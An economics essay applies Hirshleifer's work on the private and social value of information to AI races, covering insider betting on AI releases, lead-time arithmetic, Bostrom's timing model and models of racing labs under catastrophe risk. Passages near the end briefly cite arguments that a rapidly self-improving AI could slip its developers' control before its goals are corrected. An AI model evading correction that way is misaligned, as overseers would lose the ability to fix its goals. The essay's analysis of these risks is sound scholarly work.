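# Hirshleifer on the private and social value of foreknowledge, and the argument that AI races are wasteful

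## Foreknowledge: how knowing first can pay and yet help no one

The private value of information is what it is worth to the person who has it. Its social value is what it adds to everyone's combined welfare, once transfers between people cancel out. In 1971 Jack Hirshleifer, an economist at the University of California, Los Angeles, described a case in which knowledge makes its holder much richer but leaves society as a whole with exactly what it had before. People will spend real resources to get such knowledge, and those resources are lost to society.

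Hirshleifer (1971), in *The Private and Social Value of Information*, contrasted this result with the usual view that private firms do too little research because an inventor captures only part of the benefit. Arrow (1962) had argued for that view in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*. Hirshleifer thought the argument left out an opposing incentive to do more research.

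The same reasoning bears on AI races, in which firms or states spend to reach an AI capability before their rivals. The winner may gain a great deal, while society gains only from having the technology somewhat sooner. How far the comparison holds depends on the details of Hirshleifer's model, which he works out mostly through numerical examples about corn.

Hirshleifer's word for early knowledge of something that time will reveal to everyone anyway is foreknowledge. Next year's weather is his example: by next year everybody will know it, so the only possible advantage lies in knowing it now. (He treated separately, under the name discovery, knowledge of hidden facts that stay hidden until somebody works to find them.)

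### An economy that can only trade

The model has one good, corn, and two dates, now and next year. Next year, one of two states of nature, a or b, will occur. Everyone starts with the same holdings: 100 units of corn now, and next year 200 units if state a occurs or 80 if state b occurs. Everyone believes that state a has a probability of 0.6 and state b a probability of 0.4. Nobody can plant, store or make anything, so people can only trade with each other, which economists call pure exchange.

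People trade state claims, which are promises to deliver corn only if a named state occurs. Arrow called them "commodity-options" and described a contract in which the buyer pays an agreed sum and the seller delivers a set quantity only if the state occurs. Each person in the corn economy therefore begins with 200 a-claims and 80 b-claims, and can sell either kind separately.

Each person wants to maximise expected utility, which in this example is

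U = ln(corn now) + 0.6 × ln(corn in a) + 0.4 × ln(corn in b)

The logarithm makes each extra unit worth less than the one before (going from 100 to 200 adds as much utility as going from 200 to 400), so people with this utility function dislike risk. With the starting holdings, U is 9.5370.

Because everyone is identical, prices must settle where nobody wants to trade. With logarithmic utility, the price of a claim in present corn is the probability of its state times the ratio of corn now to corn in that state. An a-claim costs 0.6 × 100/200 = 0.3, and a b-claim costs 0.4 × 100/80 = 0.5. The b-claim costs more, although b is less likely, because corn is scarcer in b. At these prices each person's wealth is 100 + 60 + 40 = 200.

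Suppose only one person learns for certain that a will occur. Her 80 b-claims are worthless, but nobody else knows this, so their market price is still 0.5. She sells them all for 40 units' worth of corn and buys 133.3 more a-claims at 0.3, which gives her 333.3 units next year instead of 200. Had she learned that b was coming, she would have sold her 200 a-claims for 60 and bought 120 b-claims, ending with 200 units in the bad state instead of 80.

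Her present consumption stays at 100 in both cases, which may seem odd because she has just become richer. In *Notes on the Private and Social Value of Information*, an early working paper that presents the same example in more steps, Hirshleifer (1967) attributed this to the logarithmic utility function. A person with this function divides her spending in fixed proportions, here 100 on the present, 60 on a and 40 on b, and certainty about a only moves the 40 from b to a. With other utility functions, present consumption could rise or fall.

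Before she knows what the forecast will be, her expected utility is 10.2100 if she will receive it and 9.5370 if she won't. She could therefore give up about 57 units of corn, out of her wealth of 200, to get the forecast and be no worse off than without it.

Her knowledge doesn't change next year's harvest, which is 200 units per person in state a, so her extra 133.3 units are corn that other people would have eaten. Those people now hold her b-claims, which are worthless in state a.

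She can do better by speculating. If the news is a, she puts her whole wealth of 200, not just the 40 she held in b-claims, into a-claims at the old price of 0.3. This gets her 666.7 claims. She then tells everyone the news, and the price of an a-claim rises to 0.5, making her holding worth 333.3. She sells half of it, which leaves her with 166.7 units of corn now and 333.3 next year. If the news is b, the same strategy gives her 250 now and 200 next year. Her expected utility rises to 10.8830, and she could pay about 98 units for the forecast, nearly half of everything she owns. Speculation also gives her a strong reason to publicise what she knows, since she has sold her present corn and must sell some claims in time to eat.

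A third possibility is to sell the forecast itself. Hirshleifer thought this could be the most lucrative option, because the seller's own wealth no longer limits her profit. He recognized that anyone can claim to know the future, but did not work out how she would convince a buyer.

Suppose instead that the whole community pools its money to buy the forecast from an outsider, and everyone hears it at the same time, before any trading. If the news is a, the price of a-claims goes to 0.5 and the price of b-claims to zero. If the news is b, b-claims go to 1.25 and a-claims to zero. At those prices each person again wants to hold exactly what she already holds. Everyone eats the same amount as she would have without the forecast, and expected utility is still 9.5370.

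| Who knows | Corn now | Next year, state a | Next year, state b | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 100 | 200 | 80 | 9.5370 |
| One person, who rearranges her claims | 100 | 333.3 | 200 | 10.2100 |
| One person, who speculates and then publishes | 166.7 (a) or 250 (b) | 333.3 | 200 | 10.8830 |
| Everyone | 100 | 200 | 80 | 9.5370 |

The community should pay the outsider nothing. Information is worth something only if it can change what people do, and here it can't usefully do so, because the quantity of corn is fixed and identical people have no mutually beneficial trades to make. Hirshleifer compared spending on foreknowledge to mining gold in order to have more money. Prices adjust to the quantity of money, so a smaller stock would have served as well and the miners' labour is wasted. Under pure exchange, publishing the forecast doesn't make the expense worthwhile, and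 any resources spent on spreading the news are also wasted.

### Adding production

People in real economies can act on a forecast by planting a different crop. Hirshleifer modeled this by allowing each person one small investment. They can give up exactly 1 unit of present corn to receive 2.5 extra units next year, but must choose in advance whether those units will arrive in state a or state b.

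At the old prices, a unit invested for a is profitable only if it yields more than 3.3 units (1 divided by 0.3), and a unit invested for b only if it yields more than 2. A yield of 2.5 is therefore profitable only in b, so everyone invests for b and holds 99 units now, 200 in a and 82.5 in b. So much investment at once shifts the prices (to 0.297 for a and 0.480 for b in Hirshleifer's working paper), but not by enough to change anyone's decision.

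Suppose again that one person privately learns that a will occur. From society's point of view she should switch her investment to a, since corn promised in b will never exist. But she does better by continuing to invest for b. If she invests for a, she gets 2.5 a-claims. If she invests for b, she gets 2.5 b-claims, sells them to people who do not know better for 1.25 units of present corn, and buys 4.17 a-claims with the proceeds. So she keeps investing for a state that she knows will not come, and her foreknowledge improves no one's production decisions, including her own. Altogether she exchanges 82.5 b-claims, which will be worthless, for 137.5 a-claims and ends with 337.5 units next year.

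If everyone instead learns that state a is coming, the price of a-claims rises to 0.5, the price of b-claims falls to zero, and each unit invested for a returns claims worth 1.25. Everyone switches to investing for a and has 202.5 units next year rather than 200. Public foreknowledge has social value here because it improves an investment decision.

The gain per head from public news is small. A person who expects to hear the news along with everyone else gains 2.5 units with probability 0.6, or 1.5 units on average. If she expects to hear it alone, she gains 137.5 units if the news is *a* and 120 if it is *b*, or 130.5 on average. Her utility rises from 9.5392 to 9.5467 with public news, and to 10.2124 with a private forecast. Hirshleifer concluded that the incentive to spend on private information remains excessive.

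That conclusion is right for a secret that stays secret, which has no social value however large the community is. But every member of the community gets the 1.5 units, while only one gets the 130.5. In any community of more than 87 people, publishing the news in time is therefore worth more in total than the secret is worth to its holder, and the model applies only to much larger communities, since it assumes that one person's trades barely move prices. The social value of the news thus depends heavily on whether it gets out before others have committed their investments. Speculation helps here, because a speculator who has bought her claims wants everyone to know. Hirshleifer therefore left open whether people in an economy with production spend too much on information, since that depends on what it costs to acquire and spread and how much production improves. In 1967 he had leaned towards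 the view that markets generate too much private information and spread too little of it, and had even raised the idea of subsidising industrial espionage.

### When people would pay not to know

Early news is merely useless in the corn economy, where everyone has the same endowment, but it can do harm when endowments differ. Suppose one farmer's land yields 100 units in a wet year and nothing in a dry one, a neighbour's land does the reverse, and wet and dry years are equally likely. If they trade claims before anyone knows the weather, each can be sure of 50 units. If a forecaster announces the weather first, claims on the other kind of year are worthless, so the farmers can't trade, and one has 100 units while the other has none. Before the announcement, each therefore faces an even chance of 100 units or nothing instead of a sure 50. If they dislike risk, both would pay the forecaster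 to keep quiet until they had traded.

Hirshleifer drew this conclusion for pure exchange, and economists now call the loss of risk-sharing through early news the Hirshleifer effect. With production, news also brings an offsetting gain by improving decisions. Eckwert and Zilcha (2003), in *Incomplete risk sharing arrangements and the value of information*, call this the Blackwell effect. If the farmers have already traded when the forecast arrives, it can no longer hurt them. Hirshleifer thought this case more realistic, since trading goes on more or less continuously.

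### The assumptions behind the result

The farmers show that Hirshleifer's result depends on assuming identical people. The social value of public news is exactly zero in his example only because nobody there has any risk to share. Schlee (2001), in *The Value of Information in Efficient Risk-Sharing Arrangements*, showed how misleading it can be to treat an economy as a single "representative" person. In an economy whose total demand for claims looks like that of one hypothetical owner of everything, better public information makes every actual person worse off, while the hypothetical owner is indifferent. Disagreement about the odds complicates matters further, because each person believes he is the one with foreknowledge and may pay to have the truth revealed.

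The next assumption is perfect markets. The informed person can sell all the claims she knows will be worthless, at no cost, in a market that offers a separate claim for each state. Arrow pointed out that no real economy has such a full set of markets, and that insurance and company shares are partial substitutes. Gottardi and Rahi (2012), in *Value of Information in Competitive Economies with Incomplete Markets*, found that when some claims are missing, public news before trading can leave everyone better off or everyone worse off, even with no production, depending on what the news is about. With a full set of claims and people who start out uninformed, such news can never help under pure exchange. So the conclusion that foreknowledge is socially worthless without production is secure only for markets more complete than any that exist.

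The most fragile assumption is probably that the information stays private while its holder trades on it. Stiglitz (1981), in *Information and Capital Markets*, considered two people who pay for the same forecast. They bid against each other for a-claims until the price reflects what both of them know, so neither makes a profit and both end up poorer than neighbours who did no research. Such competition removes the profit from foreknowledge but does not recover the resources already spent on it. Stiglitz also anticipated the reply that somebody will usually find out first. He answered that this person has a temporary monopoly on the information, so the market is no longer competitive in the ordinary sense. That is a fair objection to a model of the stock market, but people who pay to know first are hoping to get that temporary monopoly.

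Stiglitz also objected that the people who trade with the informed person are remarkably naive. They would do better to keep what they own, and a stranger's offer to sell 80 b-claims might make them suspect that the seller knows something they don't. Milgrom and Stokey (1982) formalized this suspicion in *Information, trade and common knowledge*. They proved that if traders are fully rational and it is common knowledge that a proposed trade is acceptable to all of them, private information alone cannot give them a reason to make it. In the corn economy, everyone is content with her holdings before the forecast arrives, so the informed person would have nobody to trade with.

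Foreknowledge may still be profitable if prices don't reveal everything traders know. *On the Possibility of Informationally Inefficient Markets Without Noise* (2026) studies rational traders who learn from prices and whose risk preferences belong to the family that includes logarithmic utility. In one example, two traders have favourable signals and one has an unfavourable signal, and the three signals together imply a 0.881 probability of the good outcome. The trader with the unfavourable signal starts with an estimate of 0.119 and raises it only to 0.667 after seeing the price, which settles at 0.794. Some of what the other two know therefore stays private and keeps some value to them, though less than in Hirshleifer's example, where the price does not move until the informed person chooses to speak.

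## Discovery: the inventor's profit from price changes

Discovery, in Hirshleifer's sense, uncovers facts that would otherwise stay hidden, such as the properties of a material or the millionth digit of π. Whether a particular design and training method will produce an AI system with a given ability is such a fact. Nobody can find out by waiting, because somebody has to build the system. AI research is therefore discovery, and Hirshleifer's result that foreknowledge is worthless under pure exchange does not directly apply to it.

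### The heat-resistant alloy

Hirshleifer imagined that thermonuclear power would become extremely cheap if someone could create an alloy with an enormously high melting point. Either such an alloy is possible (state a) or it is not (state b). Unlike the weather, the answer doesn't depend on chance, but people who don't know it can still assign probabilities to each state. No event will ever reveal that state b is true, and Hirshleifer wrote that "no news is bad news". If years pass without the alloy, it may be impossible, or it may be possible but undiscovered.

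People therefore have to trade claims on something they can observe. Hirshleifer defined event A as the alloy being possible and somebody creating it within the period, and event B as no alloy appearing. Suppose people think the alloy has a 50% chance of being possible and, if it is, researchers have a 40% chance of finding it in time. The probability of A is then 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, and the probability of B is 0.8. A manufacturer deciding whether to build a plant that needs cheap power should use the 0.2 probability of A.

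The analysis is much the same as for corn. A chemist who has secretly made the alloy knows that A will happen, while the market still prices A-claims as if it probably won't. She has no reason to change her production plans while the secret lasts, but she can buy A-claims cheaply and then profit by announcing her success. Hirshleifer concluded that this prospect gives people an incentive to do research, and that the incentive "may quite possibly be in excess" of the research's social value. The economist David Glasner, in *Hirshleifer on the Private and Social Value of Information*, reads the passage as showing that the private incentive always exceeds the social value, a stronger claim than Hirshleifer made.

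The weaker claim is right, because the chemist may have given the world cheap power it would never otherwise have had, whereas the corn forecaster could not change next year's harvest. How much she has added depends on what other people would have done. She is responsible for the whole benefit if nobody else would have found the alloy, but for only one year of cheap power if a rival would have found it a year later. In the second case, her position is much closer to the forecaster's.

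### Eli Whitney's other fortune

Hirshleifer used the cotton gin, a machine that separates cotton fibre from its seeds, to show another way an inventor might profit. Eli Whitney patented it in 1794 and spent many years trying, mostly without success, to stop others from copying it. He and his partners had planned to do all the ginning themselves, buying raw cotton and selling it cleaned. Economists usually conclude from such stories that weak patents discourage inventors. They also recognize that strong patents restrict the use of an invention, and Hirshleifer thought cotton production would have grown much less if Whitney had been able to impose his terms.

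In Hirshleifer's view, economists had overlooked the fact that Whitney didn't need a patent to profit. Whitney knew before anyone else that cleaning cotton was about to become cheap. This would predictably change the price of cotton, of the land that grew it and of the enslaved people who worked that land. It would also affect shipping and warehousing firms, sites along the transport routes, and the wool trade. Whitney could have bought or sold any of these before word got out. Hirshleifer thought it very likely that some people did make money this way, though Whitney apparently did not.

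Hirshleifer distinguished two effects of an invention. The technological effect is the improvement in what people can produce, or at what cost, and it makes society richer. The pecuniary effect only moves wealth between people, by changing prices.

An example with invented numbers shows how the two combine. Suppose cleaning a bale of cotton costs $10 and customers have 100 bales cleaned. A new machine lowers the cost to $6, and at that price they would have 140 bales cleaned. The saving on the first 100 bales is $400. If demand follows a straight line, customers value cleaning the other 40 at $8 each on average, which is $2 more than the cost and adds $80. The technological effect is therefore worth $480. If the inventor had a perpetual patent and could charge each user the most that user would pay, the inventor would collect all $480, so the private and social value of the invention would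 be equal.

Now suppose the inventor also buys warehouse sites before announcing the machine and resells them at a profit of $300. That money comes from the people who sold him the sites too early. Society has still gained $480, but he has received $780. Hirshleifer argued that the supposedly ideal patent overpays an inventor who can also speculate.

### An agnostic conclusion

Hirshleifer found no necessary connection between the size of an invention's technological effect and the size of the price changes it causes. A minor change in locomotive design, for example, might lead a railway to choose a different route, which would make some landowners rich and ruin the prospects of others. He did not argue that society can do without patents, or that inventors generally earn too much.

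He also listed reasons why inventors may be unable to profit even from large price changes. An inventor may have little money to bet with, and if she tries to raise more by sharing her secret with investors, she will find it hard to reach an agreement. She also usually can't bet on her invention alone, because markets don't offer a separate claim for every contingency. Whitney, for example, could not be sure that cotton would become cheaper, since many other things also affected its price. Hirshleifer described himself as agnostic about whether speculative profits are more than enough to reward invention or fall well short.

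Hirshleifer's paper does not prove that people spend too much on inventions. Anyone who cites it for that conclusion is applying its result about foreknowledge to discovery. This is the first objection to using the paper to argue that AI races are wasteful.

A defender of the AI argument can reply that Hirshleifer rejected the usual presumption that private firms do too little research, because inventors can also earn income from speculation. The reply is logically correct, but it matters little where speculative profits are small. If Whitney had collected $50 of the $480 from his patent and another $20 from trading in land, he would still have been badly underpaid.

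Disagreement can raise spending further. In Hirshleifer's example, a horse race costs $100 to run, but learning which horse is fastest is worth only $5 to society. An owner who is sure of his horse expects to win $90 in bets, which is not enough to pay for the race. But several owners, each equally sure of his own horse, will share the cost, even though they cannot all be right and some will not make the profit they expect. Hirshleifer thought the same could happen with research if people who disagree about the result join in paying to find out.

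### Rivalry and spillovers

Most people who call AI development a race mean that several firms are competing for one prize. Such a contest can be wasteful even if nobody speculates on advance knowledge. Economists have studied these contests as patent races since the work of Loury (1979) and others.

Suppose a problem is worth $100 to whoever solves it, and to society. One researcher has a 50% chance of solving it, and two working separately have a 75% chance. The second researcher raises the expected value from $50 to $75, so she adds $25. But she can expect to win half of the $75, or $37.50, and $12.50 of that would otherwise have gone to the first researcher. If taking part costs her $30, she will do it, and society will be $5 worse off.

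In *On the Direction of Innovation*, Hopenhayn and Squintani (2021) studied how a fixed number of researchers choose which problems to work on. Suppose the example has a second problem, worth $60 and equally hard. The total expected value is $50 + $30 = $80 if the two researchers take different problems, but only $75 if both work on the $100 problem. Yet both stay on the $100 problem, because each expects $37.50 from it and would expect only $30 after switching.

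Time makes the crowding worse. A planner would be in less of a hurry to solve the best problems, because a valuable problem left open today will still be valuable tomorrow. Competing researchers can't count on that, since others will crowd into any good problem until it is no more profitable than the rest. When one of them succeeds, the others must also bear the cost of moving to something new. Hopenhayn and Squintani concluded that researchers in a competitive market tackle good problems too soon, because nobody owns a problem before it is solved. The result holds even when innovators receive the full social value of their work, so better patents would not help.

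Hopenhayn and Squintani's model is closer to an AI race than Hirshleifer's is. Because it assumes a fixed number of researchers, however, it can show that too many of them work on AI, but not that society does too much research overall. They also cite Lee (2020), who found that a valuable problem may attract too few researchers if it is harder than the alternatives, as advanced AI may well be.

Spillovers, the benefits of an invention that go to others without payment, have the opposite effect. Arrow also used a heat-resistant metal to explain them. If tests show that a metal withstands great heat, everyone who uses it for that purpose benefits from the tests. So do another inventor who is prompted to examine chemically related metals and anyone who benefits from that inventor's findings. To reward the first discoverer fully, the law would have to make all of these people pay, and Arrow thought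 no workable patent system could do so. He expected the shortfall to be greatest for basic research, whose results are used mainly in further research.

Even an inventor with a secure patent can earn less than the full social value of her invention. In the cotton example, an inventor who must charge everyone the same fee earns the most by charging $4 a bale, which leaves the total price at $10. She earns $400, but 40 extra bales go uncleaned, and cleaning them would have added $80 of social value. Arrow found that such an inventor captures all the benefit society actually realizes from a modest cost reduction, but not from a radical one, because she then profits by letting the price fall. He tentatively inferred that markets are biased against major inventions.

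A policy that corrects for spillovers may therefore worsen the rivalry. Stronger patents let the winner keep more of what she creates, but they also enlarge the prize and attract more competitors. A ban on insider trading would remove speculative profits without changing the competition for the prize. Hopenhayn and Squintani accept evidence that spillovers outweigh the losses inventors inflict on one another, so that markets provide too little innovation on average. This average across industries may not hold for AI, but it does mean that rivalry alone doesn't prove overspending.

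### Betting on AI progress

The AI activity most like the one in Hirshleifer's model is trading on advance knowledge of what AI developers will do. Prediction markets such as Polymarket sell contracts that pay only if a named event happens, which are close to his state claims. In December 2025, a handful of accounts bet that OpenAI would release a new language model by December 13. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on December 11, and four of the accounts together made over $13,000, according to Drew in *Polymarket Bets on OpenAI, Google Raise Insider Trading Suspicions*.

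Good timing doesn't prove inside knowledge, but OpenAI later fired an employee who had allegedly used confidential information to bet on prediction markets, according to a WIRED report cited in Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI*. The company did not reveal the details of the trades. Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading* quotes an analysis in which the data platform Unusual Whales flagged 77 positions in 60 accounts as suspected insider trades on OpenAI-related events since March 2023, including the release dates of GPT-5 and the video generator Sora.

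A release date is foreknowledge, since everyone learns it on the day. Knowing it a week early helps the person who bets on it and does almost nothing for anyone else, so these trades fit the pure-exchange model well. But the known sums are far too small to motivate anyone to develop a model. Employees also face legal risks that Hirshleifer's traders did not. According to ABC News' *Google information security engineer charged with using inside information to make $1M* (2026), authorities have charged a Google engineer with using inside information to make more than $1 million on Polymarket. He had bet on what people were searching for, not on AI progress.

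Much larger sums have gone into Situational Awareness, a hedge fund run by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. He published a widely read essay forecasting rapid AI progress and then built an investment strategy on it. The fund had reached $1.5 billion by October 2025, when Goldman (2025) profiled him in the business magazine Fortune. Fortune (2026) reported that the fund's portfolio suggested a bet that electricity and computing capacity would be the scarce resources, rather than primarily a bet on the companies that build AI models. Whitney would have made the same sort of bet if he had bought cotton land.

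The fund grew to $45 billion and then nearly collapsed in July 2026, as Roytburg (2026) recounts in *The power couple of AI is getting married in Carmel*. It had borrowed three to four dollars for every dollar of its own. When investors began to doubt that spending on AI infrastructure would pay off, memory-chip shares fell by about 30%, and rival traders, having worked out what the fund owned, bet against it. Banks demanded more collateral, and Aschenbrenner sold most of his public holdings to the investment firm Citadel for over 10% less than their market value. The fund lost 65% in the third quarter but was still up 88.5% for the year through September, according to Hedgeweek's *Situational Awareness loses 65% in Q3 after leveraged AI bets unravel*.

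This could have happened even if Aschenbrenner's forecast of AI progress was right. He was exposed to the kind of unrelated risk that Hirshleifer thought would keep inventors from speculating heavily. But his fund is a poor example of profit from a secret, because he published his forecast before he built the fund on it, while Hirshleifer's speculator buys before publishing. His profits came at least partly from disagreeing with other investors about public information, as the horse owners do. They were not necessarily a pure transfer either, since money flowing into chip and power companies may have helped those companies expand sooner. None of the AI developers in these cases paid for its research by speculating on the price changes it would cause.

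### When traders compete with AI

Traders also use AI to forecast prices, and the private value of knowing more can shrink as others learn the same things. *The opposing informational effects of AI trading* (Shimao, 2026) models investors who all see the same public records and each receive a private clue about an asset. Some have more capable algorithms, which extract more from the public records. The investors' trades set the price, and everyone's algorithms then also learn from past prices. As in the corn economy without production, nobody's forecast changes what the asset will pay.

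In the simplest version of the model, the value of extra computing power to an investor is

value = (1/γ) × I(payoff; M | p, s, F)

Here γ measures how much she dislikes risk, and M is the additional public history that a better algorithm could process. I is how much M would reduce her uncertainty about the payoff, given the price p, her private clue s and a basic analysis F of the public records. If her rivals have already done the better analysis, their trades have put much of it into the price, so she gains less by repeating it.

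As advanced AI spreads through this market, the value of an upgrade falls from 0.0233 to 0.0102 in the model's units of money. Shimao also trained neural networks to trade in simulated markets, where the value of an upgrade fell by 44%, from 0.0213 to 0.0119, averaged over three training runs. Shimao's traders reduce one another's advantage, much as Stiglitz's two buyers of the same forecast did.

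Their competition also reduces how much private information reaches the price. An investor whose AI can already estimate a company's sales from public reports pays less attention to a private clue from a supplier. In one version of the model, the precision with which prices reveal new private information falls by about 16%. Investors with weaker algorithms, however, learn more from prices, because prices now contain analysis those investors could not have done themselves.

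The falling value of upgrades suggests that an arms race in trading algorithms would slow down by itself, but it could still become wasteful before it stopped. Shimao chose the share of investors with advanced AI instead of letting investors decide whether to pay for it. A trader would still gain by paying 0.01 for an upgrade worth 0.0102 to her, even though the asset will pay the same amount whether or not she buys the upgrade.

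## The argument against AI races, and the value of having AI sooner

When several labs are close to building the same AI system, the winner can't take credit for everything the system does, because a rival would have built it soon afterwards. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested thinking of discoveries in general as acts that move information from a later date to an earlier one, so that a discovery's value is only the value of having the information sooner. A mathematician may win a Fields Medal for solving a famous problem, but if somebody else was about to solve it, the world has probably gained little.

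A lab with a close rival is therefore in much the same position as Hirshleifer's corn forecaster, except that people can use an AI system as soon as they have it. Bostrom allowed for this, and thought that having a solution even slightly sooner could be very valuable if somebody used it at once.

No prominent author seems to have applied Hirshleifer's paper to AI races by name, so the following argument is a reconstruction:

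1. If the winning lab had not built the system, a rival would soon have built it.
2. Society therefore gains only the benefit of having the system earlier.
3. The winner gains much more than that, because it also earns income that the rival would otherwise have earned.
4. Labs will therefore spend more on winning than their winning is worth to society.

The argument against AI races uses Hirshleifer's distinction between private and social value but not his model, because the winner's extra income comes from rivalry rather than speculation.

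### How long the lead has to be

Suppose an AI system is worth 100 a year to society, and the lab that builds it first earns 60 in total that its rival would otherwise have earned. If the winner delivers the system three months earlier than the next developer would have, that lead time is worth a quarter of 100, or 25, to society. But a lab would pay up to 60 to win. If winning costs 40, the lab will go ahead and society will be 15 worse off.

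The two values are equal when the lead time is 0.6 years, or about seven months. With a lead of five years, society gains 500 and the lab still gains only 60, so it will turn down a project that costs 100 even though society would benefit greatly. In general,

break-even lead time = income taken from the rival / yearly benefit to society

A lab will usually also keep some of the benefit it creates during its lead. If it keeps a fifth, it would pay up to 65 for a three-month lead, and the break-even lead time rises to 0.75 years.

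### How soon a rival would arrive

The published estimates mostly compare proprietary models with open-weight models, which anyone can download. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, counted the days open-weight models took to match proprietary models' earlier scores. By that measure, Kimi K3.1 Pro trailed the frontier by 93 days in early December 2026, and Amazon Ergo by 177. The research group Epoch AI found an average lag of four months since January 2026 on its index of general capability. The lag is longer in some fields. According to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, the best open-weight model on cybersecurity tasks matched the scores of the leading proprietary models from six to seven months earlier.

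At 100 a year, a lead of 93 days is worth about 25 to society, four months is worth 33 and seven months is worth 58. All are less than the 60 the lab gains, but the 60 is an invented number. If the winner took only 20 from its rival, the break-even lead would be 73 days, and all three leads would be worth more to society than to the lab.

The measured lags also differ from the lead time that matters for the argument. They are probably too short, because followers can study the leader's products and published research and would be slower without them. But the leader's closest rival may be another company with a closed model, and the gap between those two may be much smaller.

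A lead can also grow. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) describes an "intelligence feedback loop" in which the lab with the best internal models makes faster progress on the next ones. If this loop put one lab permanently far ahead, no rival would soon build what it had built, and the first premise would be false.

Scott Alexander's *Most Technologies Aren't Races* (2023) doubts that technologies usually work this way. He was answering people who oppose slowing AI down because China might win. He points out that Thomas Edison got rich from electricity, but this did not change the balance of power, and every developed country now has electricity. He says similar things about cars and computers. He meant these examples to show that the technologies were not races, but they also fit the argument against racing rather well, because the pioneers made fortunes from things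 that other people would have built anyway. However, other countries can be slow to catch up, as they were when America dominated car manufacturing for decades.

Alexander made an exception for nuclear weapons, because a country without them had only ordinary bombs, while a country without stealth bombers just had slightly worse planes. He thought AI would be more like the stealth bomber, unless a system could improve itself so fast that a six-month lead became overwhelming overnight. He doubted this would happen, because computing power limits progress. If it did, he thought nobody would have time to correct the AI's goals, so the winner would probably lose control of it.

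Sometimes the supposed rival is not racing. *Are you really in a race?* discusses the Manhattan Project to build an atomic bomb and the American missile build-up of 1957 to 1962. Germany had decided against a comparable bomb project in 1942, and the Soviet Union had decided against a missile build-up in 1958. In such cases the lead time may be many years, which would make winning very valuable to society if the technology were beneficial. But the main effect of these two projects was to bring forward dangerous weapons. With AI, the small gaps between models show that the rivals are real, but not how hard they would push if the leader slowed down.

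### What people would gain from having AI sooner

The benefit of 100 a year is also an assumption, and Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, gives reasons to think the true benefit could be enormous. He asks when people now alive should want superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans. He expects it to cure diseases and reverse aging. About 170,000 people die every day, so if it prevented all of those deaths, having it three months sooner would save about 15 million lives.

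His simplest model compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. Without it, people have 40 years left to live on average. With it, he assumes that everyone would keep the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the probability that the launch kills everyone, launching increases life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

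which is true whenever x is below about 97%. The result depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the same calculation would give a threshold of 33%.

People can also delay the launch. On Bostrom's figures, the average person has about a 1-in-40 chance of dying during a year's delay, but researchers get another year to make the AI safer. Suppose a launch today has a 20% risk of killing everyone. If another year of research would cut the risk to 15%, a person who waits has a 0.975 × 0.85 = 83% chance of surviving both the wait and the launch, compared with 80% today. If the research would cut the risk only to 19%, the chance is 79%, and waiting is a mistake. In Bostrom's fuller models, the best delay is usually less than ten years. It is short if safety research is very slow, because waiting barely reduces the risk, and also if it is very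 fast, because most of the reduction comes early.

The second premise still holds under Bostrom's figures, since society gains only time, but that time is worth much more. If a year of AI is worth 1,000 and the prize is still 60, the break-even lead time falls to about three weeks. However, a more valuable AI would probably also bring the winner a larger prize, and the break-even lead time depends on the ratio of the prize to the value of a year of AI.

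Bostrom's paper is also a weaker defense of racing than its 97% threshold suggests. In many of his scenarios, the best plan is to reach the capability quickly and then pause for months or a few years before full deployment, because safety research goes fastest once researchers can study the actual system. A lab whose rival is 93 days behind can't pause for a year and keep its lead. Bostrom also considers only people alive today. He notes that very long delays could in theory be best for someone who also counts future generations, if the delays made extinction less likely. Even among the living, the old and the sick have much more to gain from an early launch than the young and healthy, who can wait longer.

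### When haste makes AI more dangerous

A race may also make the AI itself less safe. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that a race would leave less time to make AI safe, divert money from safety research, and make it harder for the United States and China to cooperate on that research. It also argues that officials who could not accept falling behind might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of the AI.

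Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, quantifies this tradeoff with a model that starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Three racing labs take 18 months to get from the start to the end, with a 75% probability of catastrophe. Both numbers are inputs that Gan took from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. If all three labs instead follow a common rule that maximizes their joint payoff, they take 69 months and the probability is 4.1%. All these numbers illustrate a scenario and are not forecasts.

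In this scenario the race as a whole brings AI forward by 51 months, far more than any single lab's lead. At 100 a year, those months would be worth 425 if AI were sure to be safe. To allow for the danger, suppose that a catastrophe merely means society gets no benefit from AI, which is a very mild assumption. Over the first H years, the expected benefits are then

racing: 0.25 × 100 × (H − 1.5)

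common rule: 0.959 × 100 × (H − 5.75)

Racing gives the larger total only if H is less than about seven years, so anyone who cares about what happens after that should prefer the slower path.

Labs in Gan's model race because each bears only part of the danger its speed adds, and because going faster improves its chance of winning the prize. If Gan removes the contest for the prize first, more than 90% of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule disappears. The contest accounts for less of the gap if Gan removes the other cause first, and its average share over the two orders is 65%. That average is 44% if the risk at full speed is 25% instead of 75%.

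Gan also finds that labs would slow to the coordinated pace if every lab published its discoveries immediately, since no lab could then get ahead. Real open releases don't achieve this because they come late and labs keep some research private. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026, provides for safety audits but doesn't limit speed, so it does not slow the race in Gan's model.

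Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that making the possible catastrophe worse would not make labs hold back, because a lab would suffer as much from its rival's catastrophe as from its own. Suppose a lab earns 60 if it deploys first and nothing goes wrong, but there is a 50% chance of a catastrophe in which it loses 1,000. Its expected payoff from deploying first is 0.5 × 60 − 0.5 × 1,000 = −470. If it waits, its rival deploys an equally dangerous system, and its expected payoff is −500. The lab would prefer that nobody deployed, but it is still 30 better off going first. Doubling the loss from a catastrophe lowers both payoffs by 500 and leaves the difference at 30.

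This reasoning is fragile because it assumes that waiting does not reduce the danger. If a less hurried rival would deploy with a 45% risk, waiting is worth −450 and the lab should wait. A difference of five percentage points reverses the decision, and a smaller difference would be enough if the catastrophe were larger.

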